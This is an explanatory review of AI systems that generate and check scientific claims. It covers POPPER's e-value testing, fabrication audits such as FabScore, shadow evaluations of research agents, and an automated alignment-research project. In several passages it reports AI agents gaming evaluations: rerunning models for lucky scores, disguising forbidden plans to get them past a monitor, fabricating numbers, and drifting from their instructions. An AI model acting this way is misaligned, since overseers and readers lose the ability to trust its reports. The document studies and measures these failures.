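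The third assumption is that the decision to stop depends only on data already used. POPPER meets this one easily because it stops when the product crosses the threshold or the tests run out.

### Error rates and power

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, a collection based on published research in six fields, and on hypotheses about which genes regulate either of two immune proteins, interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. They created false hypotheses by shuffling columns in the data. Each table cell gives the error rate, which should be no more than 0.1, followed by the power.

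| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (writes analysis code) | 0.145 / 0.378 | 0.020 / 0.140 | 0.004 / 0.040 |
| Self-Refine (CodeGen plus a critic) | 0.117 / 0.476 | 0.100 / 0.183 | 0.067 / 0.067 |
| ReAct (alternates reasoning and code) | 0.078 / 0.383 | 0.000 / 0.010 | 0.000 / 0.020 |
| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 0.311 / 0.741 | 0.264 / 0.800 | 0.173 / 0.650 |
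| POPPER with a model judging the evidence | 0.152 / 0.428 | 0.016 / 0.185 | 0.180 / 0.357 |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 0.134 / 0.610 | 0.340 / 0.897 | 0.300 / 0.717 |
| POPPER | 0.103 / 0.638 | 0.082 / 0.580 | 0.085 / 0.591 |

ReAct made few errors on the gene tasks because it accepted almost no hypotheses, true or false. POPPER found more than half of the true hypotheses while keeping its error rate near 10%. On DiscoveryBench its error rate was slightly above the 0.1 limit, but Huang and colleagues counted a method as controlling its errors if 0.1 lay within one standard deviation of its average error rate. By that rule Self-Refine, with an error rate of 0.117 and a standard deviation of 0.028, should also pass, but they mark it as a failure. Even if Self-Refine passed, POPPER would still have higher power.

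The relevance checker matters most on the gene tasks. Without it, the error rate on the interleukin-2 task rose from 0.082 to 0.340, or from about 4 to 17 of the 50 false hypotheses. The checker is somewhat lenient. It rated 85% of a sample of 90 proposed tests as strongly implied, while three of the researchers gave that rating to 77%.

Tests on shuffled data cannot measure the risk that a model remembers the answer, because shuffling destroys the associations the model could have read about. The error rate on real public data might therefore be higher.

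The results also depend heavily on the language model. The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error rate on the interleukin-2 task was 0.780, because the mathematical guarantee holds only if the model proposes relevant tests and calculates p-values correctly. OpenAI's o1 had an error rate of 0.031 but found only 34% of the true hypotheses. These models all date from 2024, and current ones would probably give quite different figures.

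Nine people with training in computational biology or bioinformatics each tested two interleukin-2 hypotheses, half of which were true. Their error rate and power did not differ significantly from POPPER's, and POPPER was 9.7 times faster. But the comparison could have missed a large difference. If POPPER had accepted all nine true hypotheses, the participants would have had to miss at least five for the difference to be significant on a standard test. Two of the nine described themselves as beginners in statistical testing.

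Huang and colleagues had o1 sort 128 failed POPPER runs by cause and checked a sample by hand. The most common cause was misreading a p-value (35.9%), for example by overlooking that a test's assumptions did not hold. Ineffective tests accounted for 28.1%, tests that the main hypothesis did not imply for 17.2%, and faulty code for 8.6%. Only one run involved invented results. Most failures were therefore errors of scientific judgement, which a correct formula for combining evidence cannot fix.

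#### From one hypothesis to many

Most accepted hypotheses can be false even when the Type I error rate is low, as in the screen of 2,000 compounds. If one in ten hypotheses is true, POPPER's interleukin-2 rates would give 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.058 true acceptances and 0.9 × 0.082 = 0.074 false ones, so 56% of the accepted hypotheses would be false. Huang and colleagues warn about this and advise against treating an accepted hypothesis as an established discovery.

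They suggest the e-BH procedure as a remedy but did not test it. It compares the e-values of all the hypotheses and accepts the k largest only if each is at least M / (kα), where M is the number of hypotheses tested. With 100 hypotheses and α = 0.1, a system could accept ten only if all ten had e-values of at least 100. The false discovery rate would then be at most 10%, provided the e-values are valid. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) builds on this approach to search for behaviours of AI models and notes that POPPER tests only one hypothesis at a time.

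### Accepting a claim without finding its limits

POPPER tests the null hypothesis rather than the user's hypothesis, and accepts the user's hypothesis if it rejects the null. This differs from the approach of its namesake, the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted researchers to look for results that the theory being tested rules out.

The difference affects the scope of the claims POPPER accepts. Suppose a user enters the hypothesis that compound K kills cancer cells, and the first test, on the colon-cancer line, gives a p-value of 0.0001. The e-value is 50, so POPPER accepts the claim without testing another tumour line. If it had first tested two other lines and found no effect in either (p = 1), the product would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 50 = 12.5. POPPER would still accept that K kills "cancer cells", although only one of the three lines showed an effect.

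A rejection also gives the user little information, because it means the tests did not gather enough evidence, not that they showed the claim to be false.

Researchers could use the same arithmetic to look for a claim's limits by swapping the hypotheses. They would take "K kills at least a quarter of the cells in every tumour line" as the null hypothesis and test it on one line after another. A product of 10 would then be evidence that the claim does not hold in every line.

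Someone would still have to work out what the narrower claim should be. In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) taught agents a theory that worked in simple cases, then placed them in a simulated world where it failed. When eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had to find a better theory without help, they gave up the old theory's basic assumption in 46.1% of episodes on average. Yet in the basic software setup, none of them proposed the hidden entity that explained the failures. This task was unusually hard because the agents had to invent the concepts for the new theory. Restricting K to tumours with a certain mutation is easier because researchers can choose from a list of known mutations.

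### Refutation attempts as part of every result

Fa and Culjak, whose two agents drew opposite conclusions about vitamin D from the same survey, want every result to come with an attempt to refute it. Scientists have long known that they should try to break their own findings, but each extra check took time that they could have spent on the next paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with little effort, it can produce the most relevant attempts at refutation just as easily, so researchers have less excuse for leaving them out.

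Fa and Culjak's "falsification-first standard" covers claims that rest on existing data instead of new experiments. An agent would propose other explanations for the result, such as a confounding factor or a measurement error, and run the checks most likely to expose them. Publishers would require a runnable analysis package with each submission and encourage reviewers to have an agent try to refute the main claim. Fa and Culjak argue that reviewers now mostly judge whether a paper is plausible and new, which is too weak a filter when agents can produce plausible papers in bulk. *AI for Science*, a 2026 NeurIPS workshop, also addresses the problem of AI systems increasingly producing results faster than people can review them.

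The argument about cost is convincing for reanalysis but not for experiments. Fa and Culjak acknowledge this and criticise POPPER for working only with stored data. They cite one of its false positives, in which an agent found DNA variants associated with a gene's activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and treated the association as evidence of regulation. More analysis of the same tables might not expose such an error. *RSI for Science* describes tests in empirical science as noisy, slow, costly and sometimes destructive.

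Agents may also be worse at refuting claims than at producing them. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, the best agents tested in 2025 found counterexamples to fewer than 9% of the incorrect programs they were given, although one of them, o3-mini, could solve up to 48% of the problems those programs were meant to solve.

Agents can also search for refutations as selectively as for confirmations. An agent told to refute a true claim can try one analysis after another until the effect disappears. Reviewers would need to name their checks before seeing the results and measure how often those checks reject claims known to be true. Otherwise, the standard could remove sound findings along with false ones.

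### A record of hypotheses and beliefs

Trying to refute a hypothesis is useless if the agent ignores the result, as agents did in many of the runs Ríos-García and colleagues examined. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) addresses this with the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, software that makes an agent keep an explicit record of its hypotheses.

The agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with a probability that it is true and a prediction that could test it. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence that it certifies as sound. It may mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or higher, and as refuted only at 0.2 or lower. If the agent cannot test a hypothesis any further, it must shelve the hypothesis and give a reason. The registry keeps every entry, so a reader can see the hypotheses that failed.

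Takahara and Mizoguchi gave agents running on GPT-5.5 a machine-learned model of the forces between atoms. The agents had to find out which crystal structures this model favours in a family of compounds, and why. In one run, an agent proposed a textbook electronic mechanism, gave it a probability of 0.50, and lowered that to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58 and eventually lowered that to 0.18. The two refutations led the agent towards an exception that became part of its final rule.

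An ordinary planning agent, run three times for comparison with the same language model and computing tools, spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agents with the protocol followed evidence with a belief update 78% of the time.

This contrast is partly a result of the experiment's design. The planning agent had no registry for recording beliefs, while the software counted every change the other agents recorded as an update. The experiment shows that the protocol makes agents write down how evidence affected their beliefs, not that their conclusions were more accurate. Each run ended with a rule that correctly predicted structures the agent had not yet examined, which is better evidence for the rules. But the rules describe the model of atomic forces, and nobody has established how well they match real crystals.

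The agent's beliefs are also somewhat suspect, because it chooses the probabilities and judges its own evidence. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 was later refuted or shelved. Takahara and Mizoguchi offer two explanations: either the agent gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or it did not test those hypotheses severely enough. Hypotheses the agent made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already past the threshold for support. Many of the combined rules it presented as results therefore needed little further evidence to count as supported.

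Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest an independent auditor as a next step. The auditor could examine the registry and the evidence in it. Where a statistical test is available, researchers could also replace the agent's stated probabilities with e-values, so that a hypothesis could not pass the threshold on a favourable opinion alone.

### When adding a critic makes the results worse

The strongest evidence against relying on AI critics comes from *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It tested whether pipelines in which agents propose, criticise and try to falsify claims lower the false discovery rate. The benchmark used five language models and three kinds of task: checking biomedical claims, analysing synthetic statistical experiments and judging whether ideas were new.

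The pipelines greatly increased the number of true claims that the models did not accept. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o often answered "uncertain", which avoided wrong verdicts. In many conditions they accepted no claims, so the false discovery rate could not be calculated. GPT-5.4 instead labelled nearly every claim valid and had a false discovery rate of 0.75.

GPT-5.4 filtered out almost no claims, so its false discovery rate of 0.75 probably reflects the share of false claims in the benchmark. A system that accepts every claim has a false discovery rate equal to that share. With 20% false claims, the same behaviour would give a rate of about 0.20.

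Self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, raised the false discovery rate for every model. Among POPPER's baselines, adding a critic to CodeGen raised the error rate from 0.020 to 0.100 on the interleukin-2 task and from 0.004 to 0.067 on the interferon-gamma task, but lowered it slightly on DiscoveryBench. A model that missed a flaw the first time may well miss it again, and the revision can make a weak claim read better.

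*Propose, Critique, Falsify* concludes that changes to the pipeline alone cannot remove these biases. POPPER's results suggest that this conclusion is too strong, since removing the relevance checker quadrupled its errors on one task. However, POPPER uses a fixed formula to turn test results into a verdict, whereas the models in the benchmark chose the verdict themselves. When Huang and colleagues let a language model estimate the strength of the evidence, POPPER became too strict on one task and too lenient on the other two. A pipeline is therefore more likely to help if the model carries out the tests and a rule fixed in advance determines the verdict.

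### Independent checkers and lost findings

Researchers can still use checkers, but they need to know how a checker behaves before they trust it. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether 1,099 real research proposals were sound. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average. Even if they approved every sound proposal, their approval would multiply the odds that a proposal is sound by only about 1.35 (1 / 0.74). A harsher prompt reduced false approvals but made the models reject many more sound proposals.

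Using several agents does not by itself make a review independent. *PoTRE* (2026) added a stage in which agents in five roles, including ranking and peer review, selected among candidate answers. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, was 39.6%, compared with 49.9% for the simpler method. The paper suggests that the agents may have converged on answers that merely sounded plausible. The tests used exam questions and puzzles rather than scientific claims, but agents that share a language model could easily miss the same errors when judging science too.

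A single clean review is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. According to *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, models that searched published papers for serious errors rarely found the same ones again across eight runs. If a checker notices a certain error in 20% of its runs, eight independent runs would catch it at least once 83% of the time. But they would also raise more false alarms, and someone has to check each one.

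Researchers can measure a checker's reliability on cases with known answers and set its threshold accordingly. *E-valuator* (2025) does this for AI checkers that monitor an agent's work step by step. It uses e-values to limit how often the checker flags a run that would have succeeded, and usually detects failing runs earlier than other methods. Most of its test cases, such as mathematics problems, have known answers, which open scientific questions lack.

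Allowing the checker to answer "uncertain" can be useful. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that withholding low-confidence answers greatly reduced the risk of error in scientific reasoning tasks, even where accuracy had barely improved. But a checker could avoid every error by always abstaining, so a fair evaluation has to report how many true claims it failed to accept as well as how many false ones it accepted. POPPER left 42% of the true interleukin-2 hypotheses unaccepted. Researchers should record such claims as undecided, because treating them as refuted would discard real findings.

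Novelty checks can be especially wasteful when they reject ideas that are new. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested the novelty checks built into several AI scientists on ideas that researchers later published. The first version of The AI Scientist rejected 52% of these ideas, the second version rejected 39%, and ResearchAgent rejected 98.5%. A method that split each proposal into separate claims before comparing it with earlier work rejected only 1.5%, but it rejected 11.8% when it judged whole abstracts instead. A proposal can resemble an old paper in most respects and still contain one new claim, so a checker should judge each claim separately.

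People still need to supervise these systems. *DISCERN* (2026) tested whether agents can vet data, verify analyses and revise hypotheses under hostile review. It found opportunities for agents to assist under supervision, but they did not reliably carry out analyses on their own.

### A workflow for a small team

The forum post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* advises people who believe a chatbot has helped them make an important discovery. It recommends a review by a fresh model, a test that could falsify the idea, and a short public write-up. The following workflow combines that advice with the methods above, using compound K as the example.

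1. **Write down the claim and its falsifiers.** State the relation, scope, size and mechanism in one or two sentences, with numbers. For each part, name a result that would count against it and the weaker wording you would then use. The post recommends registering the prediction and the planned analysis publicly before collecting the data, which is free on the Open Science Framework.

2. **Lock away some data.** Store the held-out dishes' results where the agent cannot read them, since an instruction not to look is easy to break. The systems researcher Meiklejohn discarded two polished notebooks that an AI agent had helped to produce while he was building a tool to recognise songs at live concerts. In one, the central claim failed on held-out data. In the other, the agent explicitly rejected a rule for dividing recordings into 90-second segments, then used the same rule in its first implementation.

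3. **Test the tests.** Estimate how often a true claim would pass each test and how often a false one would. Run a drug that is known to kill the cells and a solvent that should not, and fix any test that gives the wrong answer.

4. **Run the cheapest falsifiers first.** Start with the immediate falsifiers, such as held-out data and a null model, before paying for new experiments. Log every analysis, including the ones that failed to run. If several tests address the same claim, decide beforehand how to combine them. E-values are a good choice if you may want to stop early.

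5. **Get an outside check.** Give the claim, code and logs to a model that has not worked on the project, with memory and personalisation turned off. The post advises deciding how much weight to give the answer before reading it, and not mentioning that the work is your own, because models tend to flatter authors. It also warns against taking a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which may talk you out of it. Ask the new model for specific errors and further tests, not just a verdict, and plant a few known errors to see whether it finds them. A specialist should then check the novelty and the most important step.

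6. **Reword the claim.** Keep the parts that passed, replace those that failed with the wording from step 1, and label the rest untested. If the results suggest a new limit, test it on fresh data before stating it as a finding. Publish the failed tests and the number of analyses along with the result.

A commenter on the post objected that much good science starts without a hypothesis, for example when researchers explore a dataset or build a new instrument. The workflow allows this, because an agent can search freely through any data the team has not locked away, and step 1 begins when someone wants to present a pattern as a finding.

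K was originally announced as a compound that an AI system had autonomously discovered and that kills 60% of cancer cells by blocking enzyme E. After these steps, the team might write: "K killed about 25% of cells in held-out dishes of one colon-cancer line and also killed cells from 10 of 30 other tumour lines. Cells without the gene for enzyme E died too, so we do not know how K works. A chemist chose K from a list ranked by an AI system."

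## Whether research pipelines reduce or amplify error

A research pipeline is the series of steps from question to published claim. An AI pipeline can make individual claims more reliable and still increase the number of false ones, because it also produces more claims.

### The share and the number of false claims

In an invented example, a field produces 100 claims a year, 30 of them false. Reviewers check every claim, catch 80% of the false ones and never reject a true one. They remove 24 false claims, which leaves 6 among 76. AI then raises output to 1,000 claims, of which 30% are still false, but the reviewers can still check only 100. They again remove 24 false claims, which leaves 276 among 976.

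| Situation | False claims left | All claims left | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 claims, all checked | 6 | 76 | 8% |
| 1,000 claims, 100 checked | 276 | 976 | 28% |
| 1,000 claims, all checked equally well | 60 | 760 | 8% |

The share matters most to a reader deciding whether to believe a single claim, while the number matters to a field that has to find and correct its errors. In the last row, the reader is no worse off than before, but the field has ten times as many errors to correct. It also has 700 true claims instead of 70, which may be worth the extra work if false claims are easy to discard.

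To keep the number of false claims at 6, the reviewers would have to check all 1,000 claims and catch 98% of the false ones. Alternatively, they could continue to catch 80% if only 3% of the pipeline's claims were false. The assumption that they never reject a true claim is also optimistic, since checkers such as POPPER fail to accept many true ones.

### Good engineering, weak judgement

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper with little human help. Agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro developed the ideas, planned the experiments and evaluated the output. Claude Code wrote and ran the code and drafted the text. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper on why one method of detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training)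 can fail. Agents4Science 2025, a conference for work with AI systems as first authors, accepted it and 47 other papers from 254 valid submissions.

Trehan and Chopra list six recurring failures.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Bias towards training data | The agent installed an old version of a library after being told to search for the newest |
| Implementation drift | When training ran too slowly, the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one |
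| Loss of context | The agent made up its own settings instead of using those in the plan |
| Overexcitement | Drafts described the work as "the first ever paper" in its area, whatever the results |
| Too little domain knowledge | The agent went on to test a hypothesis although its baseline scored 95% below established benchmarks |
| Weak scientific taste | One experiment used a single random seed, so nobody could tell how much the result owed to chance |

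Implementation drift and overexcitement lead most directly to false claims. After drift, a paper can describe a method the code no longer uses.

People prevented some of these errors from reaching readers. Trehan and Chopra themselves stopped most of the failed experiments. They also edited the successful paper twice with Claude Code, the second time to tone down overoptimistic claims. Yet they told the conference that the writing was at least 95% AI-generated and that people had done only a "sanity check" and minor copy-editing. The percentage may be accurate as a share of the text, but some of the few words people changed affected how strong the claims were.

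Four ideas are too few to show how common each failure is, and the list of failures comes from observation, not systematic counting. The models date from 2025. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and found that agents could do all the engineering but lacked the judgement to make substantial progress on the research questions.

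Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers, a design called a shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. Conference acceptance would have been weaker evidence, because developers can submit many AI-generated papers and report only those that are accepted.

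One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a tabular model's input no longer resembles its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and rented processors for experiments. Both agents searched the literature, repaired their computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments without human help on the research itself. The authors scored the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detection paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

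Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections to five failures. The agents misjudged the standard for publishable research, responded to design flaws without creativity, and did not abandon dead ends in time. They also drifted from their instructions and managed their resources badly. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

The logs contained no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to support a better story, although 7 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. The agents began with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative findings. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft.

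The detection paper still seriously overstated a negative result. Its agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Conclusions drawn from null results can therefore be too broad as well, so an AI scientist that reported more null results would not necessarily be more reliable.

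The agent had received much the same criticism before it submitted the paper. An AI reviewer in the pipeline objected that six hand-designed statistics could not establish a general absence, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than running better experiments. Narrowing is the right response when no more evidence is available, but these agents still had time and money to gather more. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found it so hedged that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done.

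Kirgis and colleagues do not treat the AI reviewer's verdicts as proof that it can recognise good research. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well.

The researchers repeated the detection experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw similar failures, except that this agent used up its whole model budget in just over two days. The evidence still comes from two research questions and five runs, including two pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The study gives good evidence that these agents fell short of a top conference's standard, but it does not measure how many of the agents' claims were false.

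### Numbers that the code does not support

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues checked 144 AI-generated papers for fabricated results, using the code that came with each paper. Their system, FabScore, treats each figure and each number in the tables and results sections as a separate claim. A coding agent compares each claim with the code and runs the code if reading it is not enough. Of 6,978 claims, the agent verified 50.0%, could not settle 28.8% and classed 21.2% as fabricated.

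"Fabricated" here means that the paper does not match the code or its results, whether or not anything was made up. Some cases are wrongly implemented formulas, while others are closer to fabrication in the ordinary sense. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached the goal, but its code generated the figure by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85.

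The rates differ enormously between sources. Some of the percentages below follow from the published ones by subtraction or division.

| Source | Claims | Fabricated | Not settled | Fabricated, among settled claims | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | 1,271 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 14% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 530 | 50.9% | 7.4% | 55% | 50.0% |
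| Agents4Science 2025, accepted | 2,438 | 11.7% | 68.5% | 37% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science 2025, rejected | 1,387 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 64% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 1,352 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The overall figure of 21.2% depends heavily on the mix of sources, so it is not an estimate for AI research in general. The 27 rejected conference papers alone account for about half of the fabricated claims. The accepted papers look better than they probably are, because FabScore could not settle more than two thirds of their claims.

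Human experts reviewed the fabrications that FabScore had flagged in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. They did not search for fabrications it had missed, but a second version of the system suggests there were many. When Chen and colleagues replaced Claude Code, which the main version used, with Codex, the system flagged 337 claims in the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270. If both versions split the papers into the same claims, the main version found at most 53% of the fabrications (142 of 270), and the true fabrication rate in those papers was at least about 1.9 times the measured rate.

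AI reviewers missed more than 85% of the fabrications that FabScore had detected in the conference papers, mainly because they analysed the text and not the code. Luo and colleagues also found that a model needed the code and trace logs to spot faults better than chance. FabScore checks a paper's numbers but not its conclusions, so a claim can pass even if the experiment was poorly designed or the interpretation goes too far.

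### Gains that held up on new tests

The clearest success for an automated pipeline comes from a task with fixed measures. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain small language models that had one of ten faults, such as deception, inventing facts, or agreeing with whatever the user believes.

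Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score from a separate evaluator and tried again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (best possible score − original score)

A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that brings no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall, even if it improves the others, so an agent cannot succeed by exploiting a single easy test.

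The winning method for a fault was the best of about 150, so the winner's curse will have inflated its score. The researchers therefore tested the methods in three other ways:

- **A held-out benchmark.** The agents never saw it, and the operating system blocked their access to it. For all ten faults, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model.
- **Larger models.** The gains remained on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had worked with.
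- **Open-ended audits.** In Petri, a testing tool, an AI auditor invents conversations meant to provoke the fault. The retrained models did better in almost every comparison.

For the last two tests, the researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which made it part of the search. They relied on Petri as the final test because they had not used its scores to select anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the Petri audits, so the results still depend on an AI's assessment.

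The pipeline also guarded against the mismatches that FabScore detects. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and a monitor compared the description with the code. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, although the reviewer was itself a language model and may have missed some cheating.

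Anthropic's public summary overstates these results by saying that Claude's fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The study's appendix shows that instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five cases. The methods passed the capability check because it had so few questions that it could rule out only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A fall in all ten cases is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The improvements in behaviour held up in testing, but the claim about capabilities should be narrowed to "without a large loss".

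Anthropic also reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Each of the 28 human participants had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed, while the automated researchers' figure is the best result of a long search. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that this is not a direct comparison.

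The agents that failed to answer Kirgis and colleagues' questions ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. One likely reason for the different results is that people had already decided what counted as progress on the ten faults, so the agent could see from a number within the hour when a method had failed. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to work out for themselves what evidence would answer the question. The two studies also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not prove that the fixed measures caused the different results.

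### Can AI do the checking?

If AI multiplies the number of scientific claims, checking has to increase too, and AI may be able to help. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether AI helps researchers check published work. The experiment assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science paper, look for errors in its code and data, and propose two further checks of its conclusions.

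Some teams used no AI, and others used ChatGPT as they liked. A third group, the AI-led teams, had to leave the work to ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

| Outcome | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found, on average | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found, on average | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
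| Proposed two good further checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams reran the analysis about as well as the human-only teams, and no faster. But the human-only teams found 2.3 times as many major errors, meaning those that could affect a paper's conclusions. The experiment does not show why, but the AI-assisted teams may have relied too much on ChatGPT, as people have in other studies of AI assistance.

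AI-led teams reproduced 37% of the selected results. The organisers had reproduced all of these results beforehand, so the teams failed on 63% of results that were reproducible. Failing an automated screen of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a result is irreproducible. Even if irreproducible results always failed, a failure would multiply the odds that a result is irreproducible by only about 1.6 (1 / 0.63). A successful reproduction is much stronger evidence that a result is reproducible, because wrong code will rarely produce the right numbers by accident.

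These figures come from an experiment run from February to November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in which people had to pass files and error messages back and forth. Current coding agents open the files and run the code themselves. Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37% as a lower bound for what a purpose-built system could do, and Kirgis and colleagues report that agents now reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. It is unknown whether AI assistance still reduces the number of major errors people find.

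An imperfect automated check can be valuable if it covers every claim. Suppose one catches half of the 300 false claims in the invented example and rejects no true ones. It would leave 150 false claims among 850, or 18%, compared with 28% when people thoroughly check a tenth of the claims. FabScore's high precision suggests that some checks of this kind would reject few true claims.

#### The danger of checking what is easy to check

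Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts part of this argument, agreeing that submissions are overwhelming reviewers and that AI is well suited to finding plagiarism, fake citations and missing code. Hullman calls such checks integrity filtering, because they test whether a paper is what it appears to be. Hullman objects to epistemic filtering, in which software judges a paper's scientific worth by signs such as replication, preregistration or stable results across many analyses.

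None of these signs establishes that a claim is valid. If a model's training data contain the test questions, for example, it will outperform other models every time someone repeats the experiment, even though its advantage isn't real. A real effect can also fail to replicate when the test is too small. A claim supported by 80 of 100 alternative analyses is not necessarily 80% likely to be true, because that share depends on which analyses someone chose to include. A rule that favours preregistered studies puts exploratory research at a disadvantage.

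The papers in the shadow evaluations illustrate the first part of Hullman's case. Both agents supplied code to reproduce every result and reported their negative findings. The papers would have done well on many automated checks, but the experts rejected both.

Hullman also expects researchers to optimise for whatever the software measures and neglect the rest. This prediction rests on economic theory about incentives, not on measurements of AI review. But some of the agents in Anthropic's project tried to get around their checks. Ten of the 39 cheating attempts involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard, so the safeguards worked, though the agents were not trying very hard to evade them.

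Leaving the final decision to people may not solve the problem, because reviewers with little time tend to accept what the software highlights. Other researchers have proposed banning AI reviews until they cannot be gamed, but Hullman considers that standard impossible to meet. Instead, developers should state what a check detects, what a detection is supposed to indicate, which decision it should influence, and when the check will mislead.

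This demand is reasonable, and it still allows for evidence that is informative but not conclusive. A successful replication on new data should raise confidence in a claim, even though some false claims also replicate, but it is a mistake to treat the replication as a verdict on the paper. FabScore mostly respects Hullman's distinction as long as editors use it to find mismatches between paper and code, but a journal that ranked papers by their share of verified claims would reward simple experiments over important ones.

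### When false claims become evidence

Errors that escape checking can also affect later research. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that AI scientists inherit the bias of a literature in which positive results are overrepresented, and may then strengthen it. The paper measures the bias by a "null result gap":

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

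For psychology, Chauhan assumes that the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful and uses the Open Science Collaboration's replication rate of 36%, which gives a gap of 0.56. The estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan describes all three as rough. Using the Collaboration's more lenient figure of 68%, which is based on pooled data, would reduce the psychology gap to 0.24.

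An AI scientist could widen the gap in three steps. Its search may find more positive papers than null results, its summaries may leave out caveats, and its automated reviewer may rate confident claims more highly. Chauhan assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to 2.18.

That number is not a finding, because nobody has measured the multipliers in an AI scientist. The first multiplier is based partly on evidence that null results are less likely to be published. The gap already includes that bias, so the calculation may count it twice. The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1. The model therefore cannot represent a pipeline that reduces the bias, for instance by searching trial registries for unpublished failures.

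The most worrying possibility is that AI systems will cite one another as confirmation. Suppose that one system reports that compound K kills cancer cells, a second repeats the claim in a review, and a third counts both papers as support. Chauhan calls this "replication laundering". Only the first paper contains any data, so the second should not change the odds that the claim is true, but a system that counts citations would treat it as an independent result. Some steps in Chauhan's argument have much stronger evidence than others.

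| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The literature contains too many positive results | Measured | Replication projects and studies of unpublished results; the size of the gap is uncertain |
| Language models overlook retractions | Measured | ChatGPT wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers and mentioned the problems in none |
| False references enter published papers | Measured | The company GPTZero reported 100 invented citations in 51 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers |
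| An AI scientist widens the null result gap | Conjectured | Assumed multipliers |
| AI systems treat one another's claims as replications | Conjectured | An argument from how such systems work |

The invented citations show that false references can get past reviewers, but even they do not establish the last step, in which another AI system relies on those references.

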